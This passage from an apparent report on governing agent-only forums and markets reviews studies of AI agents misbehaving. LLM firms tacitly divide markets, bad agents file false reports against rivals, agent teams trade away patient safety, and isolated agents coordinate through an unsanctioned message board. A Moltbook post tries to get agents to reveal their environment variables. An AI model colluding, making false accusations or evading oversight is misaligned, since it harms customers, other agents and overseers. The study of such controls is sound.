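WhatsApp has tried limits on reach with a far larger population, though its users are people rather than agents. Its messages are encrypted, so the company can't read them to find and remove false ones, but the app can restrict forwarding whatever a message contains. According to The Jakarta Post (2020), WhatsApp introduced a limit of 20 chats per forward in July 2018 and began testing a limit of five. From 7 April 2020, people could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already gone through at least five forwards.

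NDTV reports that forwarding fell by 25% after the five-chat limit. Two weeks after the one-chat limit began, WhatsApp announced that the number of highly forwarded messages had dropped by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). This is the company's own figure, and the limit would have caused some of the drop even if people were just as keen to share such messages. If everyone had been forwarding them to five chats, for example, a limit of one would reduce the number of forwards by 80%.

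The count also excludes messages that people share in other ways. NDTV notes that users could still copy text and paste it into as many chats as they liked. Poynter (2018) reports that fact-checkers in Brazil saw people save images and videos to their phones and send them again as new, which removed the "forwarded" label. Messages resent this way no longer count as highly forwarded, so the 70% figure probably overstates how much less people saw of that content.

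*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), an independent analysis of the five-chat limit, reached a more modest conclusion. It combined a model of how diseases spread with WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that the limit could delay a message considerably but could not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

The model above shows why both can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chat is a group with 50 other members and that 1% of readers forward a message to as many groups as the app allows. With a limit of 20 groups, R is 0.01 × 20 × 50 = 10. Lowering the limit to five reduces R to 2.5, which only slows the spread. The number of people forwarding the message in a single round then reaches a million after about 15 rounds instead of six, assuming enough people are left who haven't seen it.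 Lowering the limit to one reduces R to 0.5, and the message dies out.

WhatsApp's limit on forwarding probably succeeded partly because people often don't bother to get around a small inconvenience. An agent can copy or reword a message as easily as it can forward one, so the same limit would do little on an agent-only platform. But a forum's operator, unlike WhatsApp, decides what appears in each agent's feed. It could show posts from new accounts to only a handful of agents at first, and to more after a reviewer or a filter had checked them. An agent could get around this by copying its own post only if each copy received a new audience. To prevent that, the operator would have to limit the copies' combined reach, and reworded copies are hard to recognise. Honest newcomers would also have small audiences for a while.

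### Two papers a month

Limits on individuals often fail to reduce the total. For example, arXiv, the server where scientists publish papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a rise that it attributes partly to AI tools. From 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

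This was 4% more than in September, and submissions had been growing by an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. There is therefore no sign in the total that the cap slowed growth, although one month is little evidence and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without the cap.

A rate limit caps how much each participant can contribute but not the number of participants, so the total can still grow. Suppose that 950 authors submit one paper a month and 50 submit six, which makes 1,250 papers. A monthly cap of two papers per author reduces the total by 16%, to 1,050. The cap doesn't affect the 950, so it can't reduce the total much if most papers come from authors like them. If 200 new authors then submit one paper each, the total returns to 1,250.

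Authors can also take turns submitting papers. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026), a blog on astronomy and academic life, predicted that large collaborations would have different members submit. Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate, and that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, could rotate submitters in the same way. Using invented people as submitters is harder on arXiv than on Moltbook, because since January arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

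However, the cap was also meant, perhaps mainly, to share out moderators' time more fairly. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait for days or weeks as a result. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. A cap can make moderation fairer even while total submissions grow. The October total therefore doesn't show whether this cap has done so, which would take data on how long papers now wait and how much of moderators' time the heaviest submitters use.

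Before October, moderators decided case by case whether to limit someone who submitted unusually often. The cap replaced those decisions with a fixed number, which is quicker to apply and treats everyone alike but also restricts people who caused no trouble. Avasthi's examples are a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to publish the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather target the few authors who cause the trouble and use AI to check submissions.

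All of this applies more strongly on an agent-only platform, because agents can produce posts much faster than scientists can produce papers, and many owners can open extra accounts for almost nothing. An operator who needs to hold down the total number of posts, perhaps because reading costs money, has to limit it directly. For example, the operator could publish at most 10,000 posts a day, chosen at random from those submitted. But if agents submit 5,000 honest posts and 45,000 advertisements, each has a one in five chance of being published, and only about 1,000 of the honest posts will appear. The operator therefore also needs a limit on each owner to keep advertisers from taking most of the places.

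## Automatic penalties and reports by other agents

Limits on how often agents post or how many readers they reach would not stop two sellers' agents from jointly keeping prices high. Each agent makes only ordinary business decisions, but the combined pattern is harmful. An operator can deal with such patterns by publishing a procedure in advance that states what counts as evidence, which penalty follows and how an offender can regain good standing. Harm can still begin before the operator responds, but the published procedure then determines the penalty. The evidence can come from the operator's own measurements or from other agents' reports, and researchers have tested both on language models.

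### How two firms divide a market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put language models in charge of two firms that sell the same two products. In each round, both firms choose how much of each product to make, as in Cournot competition, a standard economic model. The price of a product starts at 100 dollars and falls by 50 cents for every unit the two firms make of it. In one set-up, the first firm can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. The agents saw past prices and their own profits but could not send each other messages.

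These numbers are enough to work out what each firm stands to gain:

| | Units sold of each product | Price | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 73 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 | $70.00 | $1,800 |

When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. If each leaves one product to its rival, both earn more, while buyers pay higher prices and get fewer units. A firm could then earn an extra 200 dollars in a single round by returning to the product it gave up. But if its rival did the same, the firm would earn 356 dollars less in every later round, so a patient firm stays out. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one product to itself and neither returned to the other.

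Dividing a market is collusion because it removes competition as thoroughly as agreeing on a price. The FTC, the American competition regulator, describes the deal as "I won't sell in your market if you don't sell in mine" and warns that plain agreements of this kind are almost always illegal. Agents that divide a market without communicating may fall outside that rule, but they harm customers just as much.

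### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kind of market to test what they call a governance graph. This is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the consequences of each move. The main standings form a ladder:

1. An active firm trades normally.
2. A firm under warning receives a public notice but pays nothing.
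3. A fined firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on its record, and at least 200 dollars.
4. A suspended firm makes nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

The file also specifies that warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit by keeping a more balanced mix of products for two rounds in a row, then use the credit to lower its fine by one level.

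Two programs run the graph. The first calculates how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm has specialised, and checks whether the firms change their output in step. It uses no language model, and opens a case when the figures cross a fixed threshold. The second program makes only the moves listed in the file and records them in a permanent log. A firm can still divide the market if it accepts the consequences, so this is enforcement rather than regimentation.

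For a firm that compares costs with gains, the penalties are sufficient if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In the example, each firm gains 356 dollars a round by colluding. If the evidence leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least 711 dollars to deter collusion. In a round when it applies, even the lowest fine makes colluding less profitable than competing, because the firm keeps only 65% of 1,800 dollars, or 1,170 dollars.

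The researchers compared this system with two other regimes, one with no rules and one with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions. They ran each regime 90 times, using six configurations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model ran both firms in three configurations, and different models ran them in the other three. The researchers scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe).

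| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect. It reduced the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but with GPT-5 Mini the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

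Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents obey them. In 81 of the 90 runs with the graph, at least one firm received a warning or a penalty, and the program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. A firm that had done the calculation above would have stopped at the warning, so the penalties seem to have worked at least partly by correcting the agents repeatedly.

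### What the collusion score misses

The tier depends on how unevenly the firms split the products, not on prices, so it can overstate or understate collusion. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in the original experiments often settled on quantities of about 80 and 5. If each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, the run would count as severe collusion even though the price, $57.50, is lower than under competition.

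Now suppose each firm makes 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. The price is 70 dollars, the same as in a fully divided market, and each firm earns 1,580 dollars. The tier is 0 because the split is slightly more even than under competition.

The detecting program uses the same two measures, so a firm that learns to avoid detection will also score well, whether or not its customers pay less. Lin and colleagues measured the cost to buyers separately and found that many models could divide the market, but only a few also held back output at buyers' expense. Total profits fell by 16% under the governance graph, but the fines account for some of that drop.

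The comparison with the written ban was also uneven. The researchers tried several versions of the penalties, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best one on fresh runs, while the ban had one fixed wording. Under the graph, each firm also received a notice of its current standing every round, with advice to "diversify across commodities". An additional regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the notices.

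The researchers tested their own framework in a market with two firms that could not leave, talk or return under a new name. The effect is too large to dismiss because of these limits, but they make it hard to know how much of it would remain on an open marketplace.

### Warnings and penalties in other experiments

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that the agents were not told about. Two agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 sold competing products and set their own prices. A program deducted damages from a seller's profit, and the deduction grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had worked out the cause.

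The results below use an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. Each figure is the average of seven runs.

| | Told not to undermine profitability | Told that lower prices sell more |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Automatic damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages nearly eliminated the excess in the first column, which suggests that penalties can work without reminders. The written warning removed more than half of it, a better result than the ban achieved in the Cournot markets. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the results come from one model, with seven runs per figure.

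Two other comparisons in the table matter as much as the penalty. With no rule in place, one sentence in the owner's instructions made the difference between 0.57 and −0.17. Adding a seller that picked its prices at random had the largest effect, even though the last row uses a lower competitive price to allow for the extra seller. An operator may therefore reduce collusion more by making it easy for new sellers to join than by fining existing ones, which is a reason to keep entry fees low and waiting periods short.

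Written rules did better still in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026). Across 5,280 simulated episodes, it reports no completed violations with either a written constitution or a software guard that tracked where things came from. A simpler guard let through 22 violations that the tracking guard stopped. So a written rule can work as well as an enforced one in some settings, and a badly designed enforced rule can let violations through. The ban on collusion may have failed because it required agents to give up profit, the only goal in their instructions.

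### From quantities to posts

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same graph could govern a forum if someone replaced the detector. The ladder of warnings and suspensions would transfer easily, but a detector for a forum would be difficult to build. In the Cournot market, the evidence is only a few exact numbers from two known firms, and even there the chosen measures can miss a high price.

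On a forum, a program could detect copied or synchronised posts, but it could not determine by counting whether a claim about a competitor is false. Garra's program also had data on the sellers' costs, which real operators lack, so it could calculate the competitive price exactly.

Fines also require money that the operator can take. The simulated market could deduct a fine from a firm's profits, but most forum posts earn nothing, so a forum operator would need a deposit to draw on. Otherwise the operator can only suspend accounts, which does little to deter an owner who can register another.

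### Reports as a weapon

If a program can't recognise an offence, the operator can ask other agents to report it. People often keep order this way. In a standard experiment, each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. When players can pay to punish those who contribute little, contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in the same experiment with language models, the option to punish brought no gain at any model size. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that principles from human institutions need to be retested before anyone applies them to agents.

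Reporting can also go wrong in a more damaging way. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three settings, each with its own rules of conduct:

- In the marketing setting, agents wrote posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. The rules banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
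- In the fishing setting, agents shared a lake whose fish population recovered slowly and could collapse. The rules required sustainable catches and honest reporting.

Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers created bad agents either by training a model on material such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or by telling it to win at all costs. The training material did not cover marketing, fishing or reporting, but the agents trained on it broke the rules in all three settings far more often than good agents did. Agents could report one another in every round, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

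Under the simplest rule, a single report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, this removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, because the trained bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, which nobody had taught or told them to do. Some of the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a rival, but no good agent did.

In the fishing setting, the same agents mostly reported real offenders, probably out of self-interest. An agent that depends on a shared lake gains most from removing those who overfish, while an agent that competes for votes gains from removing any rival, honest or not. But when the researchers told bad agents to win at all costs, false reports wiped out most of the fishing population within three rounds.

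The chatbot results partly reflect the experiment's instructions, which reminded every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. The researchers added this reminder because agents rarely filed reports without it. However, good agents received the same reminder and filed far fewer false reports.

### Judging the reporter

Ye and Steinhardt then tested four improvements. The first was to have a small language model check each report and remove the target only if it found a clear violation. The second was to remove the reporter as well when the check rejected the report. The other two kept a record of how reliable each reporter had been, using the formula

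reliability = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports)

The starting values are 2 and 1, as if every newcomer had already filed two true reports and one false one, so a newcomer's reliability is 2/3, or 0.67. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 0.67, the language model checks the target, and every agent that reported it gets credit or blame. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target.

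The formula is lenient with agents that mix true and false reports. An agent with 10 true reports and 3 false ones scores 12/16, or 0.75, which is higher than a newcomer's score. The last improvement makes each false report count for more than the one before. The first counts as k false reports, the second as 2k and the third as 3k. With k = 1, the three false reports count as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the agent's reliability is 12/19, or 0.63, just too low for its report to trigger a check alone. With k = 3, the value the researchers settled on, it drops to 12/31, or 0.39.

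The difference grows with the number of reports. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under the lenient formula without ever dropping below a newcomer's reliability, but only 9 with escalating penalties and k = 3.

The table shows how well each rule separated good agents from trained bad agents. A score of 1 means the rule removed both at the same rate, and a score of 2 means, roughly, that it removed bad agents at twice the rate of good ones.

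| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weigh them, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

No rule was best everywhere, but escalating penalties were the most dependable, ranking first or second in eleven of twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters worked extremely well against chatbot agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, with a score of 6.83. Against the trained agents in the same setting, it did worse than chance because it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or that the checker had wrongly rejected.

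The checker's reading uses the most resources during operation. The escalating rule required 24% less reading than checking every report in the marketing setting and 37% less in the chatbot setting, but 6% more in the fishing setting. It required less reading in eight of the twelve combinations, and 71% more in the worst one.

These scores are fairly noisy. In the marketing setting, the escalating rule with k = 3 scored 2.76 over eight repetitions and 3.40 in a separate test with four. The simulations also lasted only 15 rounds, which is too short to show a weakness of escalation. Any agent that keeps making occasional mistakes eventually loses its influence, however honest it is. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, its reliability falls below a newcomer's after about 120 reports. On a platform that runs for months, the rule would end up discounting the most active honest reporters unless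 old mistakes expired.

A dishonest reporter could also escape its record by opening a new account, which the simulations did not allow. Fake accounts would do less harm than under the simplest rule, since even a hundred of them could only trigger checks, not remove anyone directly. But each check costs money, and an attacker could aim hidden commands at the language model that performs it. The researchers did not test such an attack.

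Agents can sometimes withstand false accusations. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a system in which agents share gossip and each decides for itself whom to help. Two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, but agents running on most of the models tested compared different accounts and did better than the attackers. However, the attackers were a small minority, and no agent was removed because of a single accusation. A platform could likewise treat reports as information for other agents rather than as grounds for automatic removal.

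### When nobody takes responsibility

A reporting system also fails if agents see a problem and leave it to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude models that shared a goal and had no reason to cheat. In one task, a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

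A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a program to recommend news, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a group of agents will behave by testing one of them, or by testing the group on a different task.

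The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Programmers kept to their own part of the work, so teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

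This is good evidence of the cause but not proof, because the language model that labelled the behaviour had been told how each run ended. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chat and having agents review one another's work. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Adding a written document of safety requirements worked best, and brought teams close to the level of a single agent in nearly every case. On the news task with Opus 4.6, the team still fell 8 points short.

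Both remedies were written instructions without penalties. They worked because the agents were cooperative, so the same instructions would not restrain the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. But most agents on a platform may be more like Srinivasan's programmers, willing to help if the job is clearly theirs. An operator could assign a particular agent to review each thread and give it the power to hide posts, instead of leaving votes to everyone, as Moltbook did. On many platforms the agents' owners are rivals, so the operator would have to choose reviewers with nothing to gain from the outcome, or run the reviewers itself.

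### Prevention or moderation

The governance graph in the Cournot markets is a built-in rule because two honest reviewers could not disagree about a firm's share of output. It only partly prevented harm: firms faced the threat of a fine from the start, but most runs needed actual penalties, which came after the firms had begun to divide the market.

The reporting systems are mostly moderation, because deciding whether a post makes a deceptive claim takes judgement, and a language model made that judgement before any agent lost its place. The reliability formula is a built-in rule that selects which reports the model checks. In the marketing setting, checking reports raised the score from 1.33 to 1.89, and weighting reporters by reliability, together with escalating penalties, raised it to 2.76. The formula can't work without the model's checks, because only they show which reports were false.

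A safety lead is also a moderator, but acts before the finished program reaches anyone. The equivalent on a forum would be a reviewer who reads posts from new or suspect accounts before other agents can see them. This avoids the main drawback of removing posts late, but it delays every post held for review.

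## Harmful content, outside channels and the platform's own interests

Built-in rules usually miss a scam that stays within every posting limit, because they work on counts, prices or fixed formats rather than what a post means. A reviewer who reads posts before publication can catch it. How much this matters depends on how much harmful content a platform has and whether it arrives in bulk or one post at a time.

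### Harmful posts on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by how harmful they were. They classed 17.3% as manipulative, a category that includes fear appeals and demands for obedience, and 7.2% as malicious, which covers scams, leaks of private data and instructions for abuse. Another 3.1% were toxic, meaning insults, harassment or hate speech. The earlier study by Jiang and colleagues used the same categories and got quite different results:

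| | Jiang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | 2.5 million posts and comments, to 9 March |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| All three | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| Economic items classed as malicious | 6.3% | 48.5% |

Jiang and colleagues also report that 27% of posts carried some risk. That figure includes posts that were merely "edgy", so it is close to 27.6% only by coincidence.

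Two human annotators on the earlier study labelled only 381 of the posts. In a trial on 100 of these, they often disagreed about how harmful a post was, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.75 after discussing the hard cases and rewriting their guidelines. The model GPT-5.2 then matched their labels about 92% of the time and labelled the whole collection. Zerhoudi and colleagues say two human experts made all 44,376 labels, but Jiang and colleagues' own account contradicts this. If 1.4% of the 381 posts were malicious, the annotators saw about five, far too few to show how well the model recognises malicious posts.

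The program that extended the labels to 2.5 million items probably put too many items in the rare categories. It represented each label by 20 typical points, regardless of how common the label was. Malicious posts, with 633 examples, got as many points as safe posts, with 32,399, so the program likely labeled too many borderline texts as malicious.

Built-in rules can stop a lot of harmful content without assessing its meaning, because much of it is posted in bulk. In the earlier study, 4,995 of the 8,244 toxic, manipulative or malicious posts appeared in a single hour on 31 January. Outside that hour, about 9% of posts were harmful. One agent published 4,535 nearly identical posts repeating slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". Jiang and colleagues don't say which labels those posts received, but if most of them counted as harmful, that agent wrote about half of all the harmful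 posts. A server that enforced Moltbook's stated limit of one post every 30 minutes would have stopped nearly all of that agent's posts.

The same flood may also explain why busier hours in the study had a larger share of harmful posts (a correlation of 0.77). Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents get caught up in a kind of crowd frenzy, but a few accounts posting harmful text very quickly would make an hour both busier and more harmful.

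When an account posts both harmful and harmless items, a cap blocks both. The account with the most harmful items in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data posted 22,447 of them, but they made up only 35% of its output. A cap strict enough to stop them all would also have blocked about 42,000 other items. Two other accounts in the top ten were between 94% and 99% harmful, so closing them would have removed little else. Moderators would still have to look beyond malicious posts, because only about a fifth of malicious comments appeared under them.

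### When one post is enough

Limits on volume don't prevent harm that takes a single post. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a post written to look like an urgent system alert. Its writer told agents to reply with their environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep secret keys, and threatened to disconnect any agent that did not answer within ten minutes. Someone who obtained one working key could easily make back a posting fee of a few cents.

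Agents can also leak secrets without such a trick. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook for text in the format of keys, passwords and personal data. They found 38 distinct strings that looked like keys or access tokens, 55 that looked like passwords, and 1,237 email addresses. They tried to check the keys, partly by using them to contact the services they belonged to, but did not confirm that any worked. Some were several days old, so their owners may have cancelled them. There was no reliable way to check passwords and several kinds of token. The study shows that agents publish text that looks like secrets, but not that anyone suffered a loss.

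Deleting a post that contains a leaked key does little good once other agents have read it, because anyone who copied the key can use it until the owner cancels it. A filter that recognises common key formats can stop many of these posts, but it would miss most passwords, as well as keys written backwards, which a scammer could ask agents to do. A reviewer or a language model has to catch those.

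### Agents that meet elsewhere

Even perfect rules cover only one platform, and agents can also have email accounts, browsers and shared files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

On a forum, a link can lead an agent off the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 971,325 links on Moltbook, and almost half led to clawhub.ai, a directory of skills for OpenClaw. Most of these links were probably spam in comments. But an agent that follows one and installs a skill receives new instructions that Moltbook's posting limits don't cover.

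Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can act when something goes wrong. In the first, a single company controls every agent. On a shared platform, several organisations accept common rules, which the platform can enforce. On the open internet there is no central authority, and an owner has to rely on public infrastructure and other people's cooperation. An agent can move from a shared platform to the open internet in the middle of a task, where the platform operator's powers no longer apply.

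Some built-in rules still work when agents plan elsewhere but carry out the plan on the platform. Two sellers' agents that agree on a price by email still have to charge that price in the marketplace, where a program can measure it. Agents that organise an influence campaign in a private chat still owe a fee for every post. However, the operator loses the evidence of planning and can do nothing about harm that happens entirely off the platform.

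Researchers at Google DeepMind propose a more ambitious reply, which is to control what enters and leaves. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe markets where agents trade with one another, and call them sandbox economies. The more easily events inside such a market affect the ordinary economy, the more permeable it is. They worry about a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision, might keep a crisis inside the market. The operators would register agents, keep records that nobody can alter, and divide oversight into three levels:

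1. Automated monitors watch trades as they happen, enforce simple rules and report anything unusual.
2. A second automated system can freeze an account or payment while it gathers evidence.
3. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complicated or especially serious.

This would use people's time where it is most valuable. It also combines the two approaches, since the monitors mostly apply built-in rules and the experts moderate.

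In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned that a network of specialised agents might together develop a general intelligence that none of them has alone. They propose a market in which agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, messages to outsiders and other consequential outputs before they took effect. Each agent would need an identity tied to a verified legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would charge fast-moving agents more, slow them down or, in an emergency, pause the market.

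The paper also suggests a more precise charge for flooding a shared database, based on how closely each new entry resembles existing ones. An agent would pay a lot to add something 95% redundant and very little to add something new. On a forum, this would make copied advertisements much more expensive than original posts. It would also penalise agents that repeated a useful warning, and the paper concedes that repetition is sometimes desirable.

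Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. A market for agents is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so could also carry harm. Human checks help only if there are enough people to make them. If 10,000 agents each take 20 outside actions a day, and each check takes a minute, the market needs more than 400 full-time reviewers. Checking only large payments would reduce that number, but agents could then split large payments into small ones.

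Neither paper tests its proposals. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends pilot projects, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy supply, and *Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of its measures still need development. A single operator also cannot close off a market alone because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, a market's openness depends on the choices of everyone involved. Agents can leave a strict market for a lax one unless their owners have a reason to stay. Owners would have a reason if customers bought only from registered sellers, and the researchers mention that a law could forbid dealing with unregistered agents.

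### What the operator gains

Operators choose the platform's rules, and they want to earn income and attract attention as well as prevent harm. This report has so far treated them as wanting to prevent harm and needing only the right tools to do it.

Suppose advertisers on a forum send 2 million posts a month and will pay up to half a cent for each, while honest owners send 300,000 and will pay up to 1 cent. If the fee is half a cent, everyone stays and the operator collects 11,500 dollars a month. If the fee is 1 cent, the advertisers leave and the operator collects 3,000 dollars. The higher fee makes the forum better, but the operator earns 8,500 dollars a month less.

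An operator that keeps the fees may therefore come to depend on spam. It could avoid this by giving the money to an outside fund unconnected to the people posting, or by keeping only enough to pay for moderation.

The platform's need for attention creates a similar conflict. The posts that made Moltbook famous included mock coronations and advertisements for crypto tokens, and seven of the ten most upvoted posts that Jiang and colleagues collected were also among the ten most downvoted. A site whose value depends on publicity has little reason to make such posts less visible. Large numbers of posts and accounts also look impressive to a buyer, even if a few scripts produced most of them. Moltbook told agents to check in more often when it was already struggling with floods of posts. Nobody outside the company knows why, but limiting activity would have made the site look less lively.

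The best reply is that platform operators also lose from a bad forum, because owners pay for their agents to read posts and can leave if the posts are worthless. This restrains an operator only if owners notice what their agents are reading, and many won't.

Outside scrutiny could make up for some of this. An operator could still set the price, since it knows the platform best, while publishing how much it earns from fees, how many posts each limit blocks and how many accounts have the same owner. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate markets and intervene. They suggest that licensed auditors and insurers could compete to check whether operators meet public standards. But auditors who depend on operators for business may be lenient, so someone other than the operator should choose the auditor. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that whoever controls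 the central identity and enforcement systems could disable them or use them as a weapon.

### Appeals and unequal budgets

Automatic penalties will sometimes punish an owner whose agent has been hijacked. The operator can limit the damage by freezing a stake first and taking it only after the owner has had time to respond. It should notify the owner as well as the agent, because the agent might not pass the notice on.

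Agents can also flood the operator with appeals, since writing a long and plausible complaint takes them very little effort. A small deposit, which the operator returns if the appeal succeeds, would discourage this, but poorer owners might give up on good appeals. One free appeal per penalty would be fairer if penalties are rare.

Secret rules make appeals harder. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hiding the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below the limit. The measures of collusion in the simulated markets showed that this danger is real. But owners can't contest a penalty under a rule they don't know, or adjust their agent's behaviour to avoid it. An operator could publish the conditions for losing money or an account, and keep secret only the signals that start an investigation.

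Charges also burden poorer owners more, and their disadvantage may grow. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which richer owners buy more capable agents, which negotiate better deals and make their owners richer still. They propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody preferred someone else's share.

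A forum could apply this by giving each owner 300 free posts a month and charging for the rest. Honest owners who post ten times a day would pay nothing. The allowance is equal only if the operator can tell owners apart, and owners could still sell their allowances to advertisers. The researchers admit that equal budgets don't make agents equal, because a more capable agent will bid more cleverly. They also admit that people without agents would be left out.

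### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already sets minimum duties for platforms. It was written for services with human users, but its definitions can cover agents through their owners. The Act defines a "recipient of the service" as "any natural or legal person" who uses it (DSA Observatory, *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, 2022). An agent is neither, so presumably its owner is the recipient and holds the rights that come with that status. People who only read an agents' forum are also recipients, because the definition includes seeking information. British law, by contrast, can treat a bot itself as a user.

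Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials the DSA* explains that the duties depend on the type of service. Every service the Act covers must have a contact point in the EU and describe its moderation policies in its terms. A service that stores users' content must also let people report illegal material and must act on those reports. Online platforms must also handle complaints, explain how they recommend content, and avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the Act, includes a requirement that users be able to contact the service by means that are not solely automated, so an operator who left all correspondence with owners to an agent would violate the Act.

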